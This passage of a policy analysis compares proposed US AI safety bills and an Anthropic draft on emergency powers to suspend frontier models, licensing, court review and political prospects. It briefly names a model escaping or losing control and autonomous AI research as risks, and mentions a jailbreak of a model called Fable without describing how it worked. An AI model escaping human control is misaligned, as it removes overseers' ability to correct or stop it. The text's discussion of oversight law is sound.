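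The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed emergency procedure. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. A provisional order would last 45 days. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

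The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to the federal trial court in Washington and appeal to the D.C. Circuit. Violating an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. Trahan's November revision still lets the government block dangerous models, although the details of the procedure may change. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revision contains no binding federal safety standards.

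MONITOR would bar developers from releasing a model without approval, so the government would not have to discover an emergency first. Independent organisations would test the models, as under FRONTIER. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect turn the Trump administration's present approach into law. That would be an improvement if the law included published criteria and deadlines. A company refused approval could normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act unless Congress limited that right. But a licence for release would not cover theft of a model or its use inside the company.

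SAFE deals with that problem by placing government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. The Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. CAISI, the department's testing body, could limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require human oversight of the developer's research. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which models build their successors without people directing the work. Neither of the other two bills addresses that danger directly.

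The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes due process and an emergency power for a "serious and immediate danger". The Secretary would get that power almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. SAFE has the strongest tools of the three bills, but also the longest period in which officials would have only the emergency power.

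Anthropic's own draft would give officials the least freedom. The Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, even in an emergency, and Baker Botts notes that no other agency could suspend one. The danger would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, which leaves out nuclear and chemical weapons. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. He is probably right, mainly because officials would lose other powers they might need if the danger were not on the list. The need for a court order matters less, since a judge can issue a temporary one within hours.

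None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Trump prefers voluntary measures, and the accord he signed in September with the heads of the largest AI companies relies mostly on them. A White House group called the SI Force has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. SAFE has one Republican sponsor, and the other two proposals have none.

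### The four grounds compared

The last column of this table follows the FRONTIER Act as introduced. The other columns describe powers that officials already have.

| | National security | Economic security | Public health and safety | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours for an export letter | Often months; a tariff can take over a year | Months for approval; a medicine can be suspended at once | Immediate provisional order |
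| Evidence required | An official's judgement of a threat | Signs of dependence or a weakened industry | Tests by the company that show the product is safe | Foreseeable, material risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Openness | Often secret | Tariff reports published; takeover reviews mostly confidential | Published rules and many published reviews | Published safety plans and redacted audits; orders go to Congress |
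| Court review | Very limited for export controls, fuller for supplier bans | Limited; judges rarely question the president's finding | Ordinary review of agency decisions | Fast hearing, then federal court |
| Harms covered | Attack, spying and sabotage | Lost supplies, industries or technological lead | Injury and illness from almost any source | Large single disasters involving weapons, autonomous crimes or loss of control |

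Suppose the FRONTIER Act had been in force in June 2026, when officials learned of the jailbreak in Fable. To use its emergency power, Lutnick would have had to decide that a technique for finding software flaws created an impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic would probably have had a chance to repair the filter first. At the hearing, the government would have had to answer the company's evidence that weaker models could find the same flaws. It might have won by presenting evidence that the technique also worked on much harder targets.

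Lutnick could have avoided all this by sending the same export letter. The FRONTIER Act would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but they could still cite a different ground. Lutnick could have cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would use the model. Anthropic would then have had to argue that this danger was the same as the catastrophic risk, and export law would have given it far fewer ways to make that argument in court.
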